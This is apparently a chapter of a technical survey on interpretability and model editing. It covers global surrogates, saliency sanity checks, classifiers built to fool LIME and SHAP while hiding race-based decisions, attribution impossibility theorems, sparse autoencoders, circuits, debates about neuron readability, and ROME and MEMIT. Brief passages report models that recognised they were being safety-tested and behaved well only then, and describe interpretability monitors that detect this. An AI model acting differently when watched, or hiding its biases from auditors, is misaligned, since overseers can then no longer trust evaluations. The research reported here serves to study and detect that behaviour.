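LIME's linear model holds only near one case. A *global surrogate*, usually a decision tree or a set of rules, imitates the network everywhere. Somebody runs the network on many inputs, records its answers, and trains the surrogate on those answers instead of the true labels. The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the two agree:

fidelity = (number of cases where surrogate and network give the same answer) / (number of cases)

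Stan and colleagues counted 79 studies, more than a quarter of those in their review, that extracted rules, trees or other symbolic descriptions from trained networks. They list "surrogate drift" as a typical pitfall. If someone retrains the network, a surrogate fitted earlier may no longer match it.

In a recent version, *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolve the rules. They start with 100 rule sets, then recombine and mutate them over 200 generations, favouring those that agree with the network most often. Rewarding short rule sets as well reduced the average number of conditions on heart-disease data from 132 to 7. They trained each network on patients whose measurements fell in the middle of the range, then tested the network and the rules on similar patients and on patients with extreme values. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses when the middle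 range covered 80% of the data.

| Data | Conditions in the rules | Network, middle | Rules, middle | Network, extremes | Rules, extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.5 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 75.9 | 92.5 |
| Heart disease | 7.0 | 88.8 | 89.3 | 77.7 | 84.8 |
| Diabetes | 5.8 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 69.2 | 69.8 |

The last two columns are good news for diagnosing patients, which is how Kodavanti and colleagues present them, but bad news for understanding the network. The paper reports accuracy on the test patients but not fidelity, though the breast-cancer row sets limits on it. In the middle range the network made no mistakes, so fidelity there was about 95%. At the extremes the rules were right 16.6 percentage points more often than the network, so the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of those patients. A doctor who read the rules would see a sensible account of breast cancer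 and no sign that the network misdiagnoses a quarter of unusual patients.

The team also evolved rules without the original data, using the network's outputs for random inputs. These rules were 0.7 to 7.5 points less accurate on middle-range patients than rules evolved from real patient data with no reward for being short.

High fidelity would not be enough either, because a surrogate can match the original model's outputs but compute them differently, as in Rudin's example of the rearrest model.

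### Maps that survive a scrambled network

Saliency maps are harder to check than surrogates, whose agreement with the network can be measured. There is no known correct map to compare them with, and a map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks convincing whether or not it reflects what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested such maps by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the map each time. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are gone.

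Plain gradients changed as the network's layers were randomized, and so did GradCAM, a coarser map computed at a late layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture throughout, as did its combination with GradCAM. Both resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use the network at all. With Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after many layers had been randomized, but which pixels counted for the prediction and which against it became random almost immediately. A person looking only at brightness could miss that change.

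In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures, but their Guided Backprop maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. An analyst could also have mistaken their Integrated Gradients maps for those of a network trained on the correct labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the pictures. In a photograph of a single bird, there is little to highlight except the bird. The paper instead used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good map had to highlight the object its network was trained to name, and both plain gradients and Guided Backprop did so. The original test therefore gives less reason to prefer one method over another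 than it first seemed to, but it is still a fair warning against judging maps by how reasonable they look.

### Models built to mislead

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminate while their explanations look harmless. In tests on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, the classifier built to fool LIME decided by race alone for every held-out defendant, yet LIME always ranked an irrelevant feature first. The classifier built to fool SHAP matched a purely race-based one on 91% of defendants, and SHAP ranked something other than race first for 84%. SHAP was harder to fool when the irrelevant information was spread over two features.

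Both methods rely on the model's outputs for artificial cases, which may differ from its outputs for real people. This result matters to a regulator judging a model from a supplier with a reason to hide its bias, because a harmless-looking explanation is then no evidence that the model is harmless. The result does not show that ordinary training produces models with this mismatch.

### A theorem about what the scores can reveal

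Attribution scores can mislead even when the model was not built to deceive. For example, a patient with a temperature of 39°C might want to know whether the predicted risk would fall if the fever did. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients may not help answer a question like this.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. The score must then equal the prediction minus the average prediction. If the risk at 39°C is 0.3 and the average is 0.2, the score is 0.1, whether the curve is rising or falling at 39°C. Someone could also give the model any other score without touching its behaviour near 39°C, by changing its predictions for patients with quite different temperatures. The theorem extends this to many features. It needs the following conditions:

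- The scores add up to the prediction minus the average over the baseline cases.
- If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- Some baseline cases lie outside the range the question is about. For the patient, that means people with temperatures well away from 39°C.
- The model could be any of a rich family that includes functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can be.
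- The user has only the scores to go on, and wants a guarantee that holds for every model in the family.

Any rule for reading the scores, such as "a positive score means the risk is rising", has one guaranteed chance of being right about models in which the risk is rising and another for models in which it is falling. These two chances add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

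A worst-case result doesn't show how well the methods work on networks that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and tested how well the scores predicted whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

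The theorem still leaves users some reliable options. Most attribution methods give the right answer for a linear model, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes because it measures the slope. A user can also skip the scores and test the model directly, by changing the temperature and running it again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs reacts to a ten-pixel watermark. The check would never raise a false alarm and would catch a real dependence more than 90% of the time.

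Researchers have made this kind of mistake in published work. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement for cancer trials had no effect on how well patients did. The two-feature model above shows why that conclusion does not follow.

### When two features carry the same information

Recent work examines how retraining a model can change its explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a lender whose data includes income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. A model can rely on either and predict equally well. If the model is trained 20 times, changing only the random starting point, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest.

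They prove that no way of ranking features can avoid this. A ranking that reflects each model must put income first for one and the debt ratio first for the other, but a ranking that stays the same after retraining must give both models the same order. No method can do both if it must always rank one of any two features above the other. They checked the proof with the software Lean. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

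Caraker and colleagues intend this partly as a defence of SHAP, which they say correctly computes each model's Shapley values. They think the mistake is reading one model's ranking as a fact about the data. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable. This is sensible for studying what drives loan defaults, but it helps less with repairing a model already in use, because the average doesn't describe that particular model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds that even exact Shapley scores can break a reasonable consistency requirement when one feature largely duplicates another.

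### Why these explanations give no handle for editing

Suppose SHAP gives asthma a score of −0.4 for a pneumonia patient, and a doctor changes it to +0.4. This changes the explanation, but the network will still predict the same risk for the next patient with the same records. The network doesn't use SHAP scores to compute its predictions, whereas the additive model does use the height of its asthma graph.

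Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use this difference to define the two approaches. A model is interpretable by design if it uses its readable parts to compute its output, so that changing those parts directly changes the output. Attribution scores and surrogates don't meet this definition, however accurate they are. Editing them doesn't change the model's output, so they fail the first of the five tests, which is whether an edit takes effect.

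An engineer also can't tell from the scores which weights to change. The scores assign credit to inputs, and even in the small 1997 network no single weight carries the effect of an input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add that attribution often measures sensitivity to small changes, which may not be the changes a person has in mind. Their company, Guide Labs, builds a rival kind of model, so they have an interest in making this criticism, but experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues support it.

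A surrogate's rules are easier to edit than a list of scores. Kodavanti and colleagues hope experts will edit their surrogate's rules, but they leave the tools for doing so to future work. A hospital could replace the network with the edited rules, but it would then be relying on a readable model and would have to accept that model's accuracy. Otherwise, someone has to train the change into the network, as one system described in a later section does.

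### Repairs that began with an explanation

Explanations of this kind have still helped people find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

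The same researchers tested whether people without machine-learning knowledge could edit what a model had learned. The newsgroup classifier, a support-vector machine rather than a neural network, was 94% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on religious and atheist websites. Crowd workers read LIME's explanations for ten posts and struck out words that seemed irrelevant to religion. Software then removed those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. After three rounds of under four minutes each, accuracy on the websites had clearly improved, although the workers had never seen those sites.

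The workers changed the classifier by removing words from its data, however, and could not tell in advance what it would rely on once those words were gone. When the researchers removed message headers, for instance, it began to rely on the names of people who posted often. Each new round therefore began with explanations of the retrained classifier, and by the end the workers had removed about 200 words on average.

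## Reading the inside of a trained network

The methods in the previous section mostly rely on a network's inputs and outputs. The network's owner can also record every number it computes in between. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a trained network from these internal numbers. If it fully succeeded, people could read ordinary networks and would have little reason to accept the restrictions of a model built to be readable.

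Most of this work concerns large language models, which predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers (2,304 in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B), and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Some layers consist of hidden units, called neurons, much like those in the 1997 pneumonia network. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens. The numbers a model computes while processing a text are its *activations*.

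### Finding information with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that someone trains on activations. To find out whether a model registers that a user intends harm, a researcher collects texts with and without harmful intent, records the activations x at one layer, and fits a logistic regression:

P(harmful) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations contain the information. Koh and colleagues used such a probe to try to recover bird attributes from ordinary networks. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a simple, boring technique that works.

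A network may contain information that it doesn't use. Suppose two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, are both 1 for patients with asthma and 0 for everyone else, and the output is 2h₁ + 0h₂. A probe on h₂ detects asthma perfectly, but setting h₂ to 0 doesn't change the output. Setting h₁ to 0 lowers the output by 2 for every patient with asthma. An *intervention* like this, which changes a component and runs the network again, is stronger evidence that the network uses the information than a successful probe is.

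An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because when one component is switched off, others may make up for the loss. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, list this "self-repair" among the obstacles to understanding networks completely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. So a neuron can help supply a fact even if the model still gets the fact right without it.

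### Separating concepts that share neurons

A probe can only detect a concept that someone already has in mind. Researchers would like to find other concepts by checking what each neuron responds to, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One well-known neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

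The usual explanation is *superposition*. On this account, a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it gives each concept a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, and adds up the patterns of whichever concepts are present:

x = Σ aⱼfⱼ

where fⱼ is the direction for concept j and aⱼ is its strength, which is usually 0. Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way, with the directions (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87). To read off a concept, multiply the activations by its direction, add up the products and treat a negative total as 0. If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1, 0 and 0, as they should be. If the second and third are present together, the activations are (−1, 0), and each reads as ½ instead of 1. The scheme works as long as concepts seldom occur together. But the first neuron takes part in all three,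 so looking at it alone reveals little.

If networks work like this, somebody has to separate the concepts before reading them. The main tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It turns the activations x into a much longer list z and then rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)  
x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions dⱼ to minimise

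‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps most of z at 0. Each entry of z is a *feature*, with a direction dⱼ and a condition for when it is active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time. The features come without names, so a language model usually reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a short description, such as "math expressions".

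The reconstruction is never perfect. Researchers often report the *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation. One of the Gemma autoencoders scored 0.85. The missing part may matter more than that figure suggests. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's copy usually makes a language model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda agreed with the general point but replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do properly.

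### A circuit and its causal test

A *circuit* is a group of connected components that together produce some behaviour. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, looked for one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The model answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly. When they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

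The explanation involves attention. An attention head, the unit that does the copying, computes a list of numbers called a query at the current token and another called a key at each earlier token. It multiplies the query and key together to get a score, and copies more from tokens with higher scores. Since the activations are roughly a sum of features, the score is roughly a sum over pairs of features:

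score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢkⱼmᵢⱼ

where qᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current token, kⱼ is the strength of feature j at the earlier token, and mᵢⱼ comes from the head's weights. Goel and colleagues found that features for detecting harm, on the key side, combine with refusal features, on the query side, to lower the score of the correct option. The relevant heads then fail to attend to it.

To test this, they suppressed a single refusal feature on the query side and asked the questions again. Accuracy rose to 93%, with about 120 correct answers instead of 62. This shows that the wrong answers depend on the refusal feature. A probe could not have shown this, because it could detect harmful intent whether or not the wrong answers depended on it. The test is weaker evidence for the rest of the circuit, because suppressing refusal might restore the correct answers without acting through these heads.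 Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Reading circuits directly from the weights would be simpler than running the model, but even a perfect list of features might not make this possible. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. All the features pass through the same short list of numbers, so the calculated connection between two of them can be large even if they are never active together. Many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, and someone who read only the weights could mistake them for working parts of the model.

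### Nearly random features

A circuit made of features is only as informative as the features themselves. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features, starting with artificial activations built from known directions. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When every direction was equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, which strictly limits the number of active features, found 99.9%.

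They then made some directions much rarer than others, as some concepts are in real text. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found between 7% and 9%. Nearly all of the directions found were the most common ones, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare fault.

Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training they restricted. In one version, each feature kept its random starting direction. In a milder version, training could move each direction up to about 37 degrees from its random start. A third version fixed at random what each feature responds to, and training could adjust only the feature's threshold and direction.

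One of their tests was an intervention in which software transfers some of the feature values for "Tokyo" into "Paris" while the model processes "Paris is in France". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The table gives scores for this test and for reconstruction.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
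| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Responses fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

A language model could also use descriptions of the near-random features to predict when they would be active, with an accuracy of 0.88 compared with 0.90 for trained features. The autoencoder with fixed random directions did as well as the trained one at detecting a concept such as sentiment with a single feature; both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

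The "near random" restriction is looser than it sounds. A direction 37 degrees from its starting point still has 80% of its length along the original line, but the other component is 60% of its length and can point in any perpendicular direction. With 73,728 features, that leaves plenty of room to learn. The experiment shows that a high score on these tests, even the causal one, is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the units the network uses. It does not show that training achieves nothing, because the completely random directions did clearly worse on both measures in the table. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders rather than a verdict against autoencoders.

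### Whether the neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread the early evidence for superposition, which he had helped find. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that people can study most neurons directly, without a second model to untangle them.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were right, the smaller ones should have packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He reports that their neurons instead covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network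 had several. The original example of superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

For language models, his explanation is that a neuron starts by responding to one thing and then comes to respond to others connected to it. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call these responses unrelated.

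The figures that drew most attention come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots; about 7% have two related functions; and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

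These percentages depend on judgement. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job depends on how weak a response the auditor counts and how broadly the auditor defines the job. Cammarata acknowledges this and says he included a number because early reviewers felt lost without one. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activity, but the samples were small.

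MIT Technology Review gathered reactions to the essay, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata conceded that it is not a full solution and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

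Hilton's figure and Cammarata's do not necessarily conflict. A person could know the main function of 90% of the neurons without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Potts's objection is harder to answer with the essay's percentages, because they rest on preliminary audits and on judgements about what counts as one function.

In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Tigges and colleagues studied a larger Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, or "experts". When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Software agents then wrote a description of each neuron studied. Given the description, a language model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random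 text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random passages will be about something else. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

Independent work partly supports Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when it fires for either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the Gospel of John, a pairing that looks arbitrary if only the inputs are considered. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

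The sparsity result looks less encouraging across many models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also left out a group of neurons that is always on. Counting that group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. To test the 90% claim, inneratom-ai plans a labelling study.

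Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would work on practical safety problems instead. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they were disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, improving scores such as reconstruction error without learning whether the features were useful. The features later gave mixed results on practical tasks. For instance, the team had expected a probe built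 on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods beat them when people already know which concept they want to detect or change. One influence on Nanda's team was a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had shown no misbehaviour, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. A rough understanding of the model was enough for Anthropic's researchers to suppress that recognition, using a direction computed from a single pair of prompts, and misbehaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases.

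Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on safety work that can be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading only the written reasoning may miss problems. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour, where it matters what happened inside the model.

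One method that fits the new priorities translates activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph in place of the list of features. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model registered that it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding and does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic already bases monitors on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

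Neither laboratory's change of strategy settles the argument over neurons, because both were deciding what would be useful soon rather than what is possible. DeepMind's change also came before Cammarata's essay, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that complete reverse-engineering remains one reasonable bet among several.

### How close this comes to a model built to be readable

The features of a sparse autoencoder don't meet Gao and colleagues' definition of interpretable by design, because the network computes its output without them. The network does use its neurons. If people can also describe those neurons accurately, an ordinary network has readable parts that nobody designed, and the distinction between building a readable model and explaining a trained one becomes much less sharp.

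Such a network would still be much harder to read than the additive pneumonia model. The height of the asthma graph is exactly what asthma contributes to the score, whereas Goodfire's descriptions of neurons are approximations that work best when the neurons are strongly active. The pneumonia model also has only 56 graphs, so a doctor can look at all of them. Nobody can check 286,000 neurons for every token, though software agents may be able to do some of the checking.

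The pneumonia team wanted assurance that the network contained no other dangerous patterns like the asthma one. They could have used a probe and an intervention to look for a pattern they suspected, such as pregnancy lowering the predicted risk, and a sparse autoencoder might have revealed one they had not suspected. But they could not have used these tools to confirm that they had found every such pattern, because the autoencoder's reconstructions are incomplete and rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. On present evidence, for someone who has to approve a whole model, explanations recovered after training are not as good as a model built to be readable. They can be enough to trace the cause of a known fault, as in the experiment on harmful intent.

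For the largest models, people may have little choice but to use these tools. Nanda, Engels and colleagues saw no sign in 2025 that models built to be readable would become cheap enough at that scale. The tools could also help with neurosymbolic models. If a car's "red light" symbol turns on for pedestrians, researchers could intervene inside the image network to help find which internal features cause the mistake.

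## Editing an ordinary network after training

Someone who has traced a mistake to one part of a network still has to change that part without breaking the rest. They can make a lasting edit by changing some of the weights, or they can leave the weights alone and alter the activations each time the model runs, which researchers call *steering*. Both methods change numbers that nobody designed for people to edit.

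### Overwriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a language model stores a fact and overwrite it there. Their main model, GPT-2 XL, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To locate such facts they used *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times on each prompt. In the first run, they recorded the model's normal activations. In the second, they added random noise to the subject, "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. In the third, they added the noise but restored one recorded activation, to see how much of the answer's probability came back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points.

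Most of that recovery ran through the layers of neurons, not the attention layers. Meng and colleagues therefore treated a neuron layer as a memory. Its first half turns the subject into a list of numbers, the *key* k. A weight matrix W then turns the key into another list, the *value* v = Wk, which carries what the model knows about the subject. To change a fact, an editor picks a new value v\* for the subject's key k\* and adjusts W so that it produces v\*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible. The solution is

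Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Ŵ is the new matrix, and v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the desired value and the current one. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of other text. The software estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the change away from directions common among those keys. The raised T means that a column is written as a row. The change is a column times a row, which gives a matrix of rank one, so the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

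A toy layer with two inputs and one output is small enough to edit by hand. Let a negative output mean Seattle and a positive one Paris. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), the Seattle Aquarium has the key (0.6, 0.8), and W is (−1, −0.5), so both outputs are −1. To move the Space Needle to Paris, somebody could simply add 2 to the first weight. Its output becomes 1, but the aquarium's becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the aquarium has moved to Paris as well. With a C computed from these two keys, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75) and Λ is 2, which gives

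Ŵ = (−1, −0.5) + 2 × (1, −0.75) = (1, −2)

Now the Space Needle's output is 1 and the aquarium's is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, as before. The edit can change one output without disturbing the other only because there are as many inputs as keys. A real layer handles far more subjects than it has inputs, so an editor can keep the disturbance to other outputs small but cannot remove it.

In the real model, software finds k\* by averaging the key over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It finds v\* by repeatedly adjusting the value until the model completes the prompt with "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model would continue "Space Needle is a". The person making the edit supplies the sentence and doesn't need to understand either list of numbers.

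Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts, which the model could not already have learned. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL rated the new answer more probable than the old one, and the percentage in which it still rated the true answer more probable for similar, unedited subjects.

| Method | New fact | New fact, reworded | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
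| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model then described him as working with the physician Joseph Lister, but still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy and astrophysics. It also credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine, a claim that was not part of the edit. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible new claims with no basis. They also note that an edit works in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location in the model doesn't change the separately stored fact that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle.

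### Thousands of facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands in a batch. It no longer insists that every new key produce exactly its new value, and instead minimises the total squared error over old and new facts together. The change to add to W is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the differences between the target and current values for those keys. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly the edit preserves old facts. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights).

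After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J using real facts, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 21.0% on the new facts and 0.9% on the unrelated ones. Plain fine-tuning did better than ROME, with 69.6% and 24.1%.

### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

The edits in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* worked best in the middle layers, which also had the strongest causal tracing effects on average. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stored facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the match fact by fact on 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that it disappeared. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in that model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with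 stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still succeeded. Because all the layers add to the same list of numbers, an editor can probably outweigh a fact stored in one layer by writing a stronger contradiction in another. Hase and colleagues also designed a version of the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. In that version, the tracing results were somewhat related to whether edits succeeded, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

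Later work has found better ways to choose which layer to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) picks layers by their gradients. Across three models and five datasets, ten successive edits to these layers scored 7.9% better overall than edits to layers picked by causal analysis.

Someone who explains an ordinary network in order to repair it may find that even a correct account of where a behaviour comes from doesn't show where to change it. In the additive pneumonia model, by contrast, a doctor sees the effect of asthma in one graph and changes it in the same graph.

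### The five tests

Edits take effect less often than the early figures suggest. The usual tests supply the earlier words of the correct answer while checking each next word, which nobody does when using a model. *EtCon* (2025) describes a more realistic test, in which the prompt asks the model to reason step by step, the model writes until it stops, and a stronger model judges the complete answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) scored the same single edits both ways. ROME's success rate fell from 95.5% to 58.5% on a set of ordinary questions and from 99.6% to 83.6% on a set of false facts. The success rate of MEND, which trains a second network to propose the weight changes, fell from 96.7% to 28.8% on another set.

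An edit usually carries over to rewordings of the changed fact, but not to its consequences. If a model is edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, it should also say that the Space Needle is in France and that a visitor needs euros. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for such related facts and found that stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts that follow from it, and describes this kind of generalisation as the hardest.

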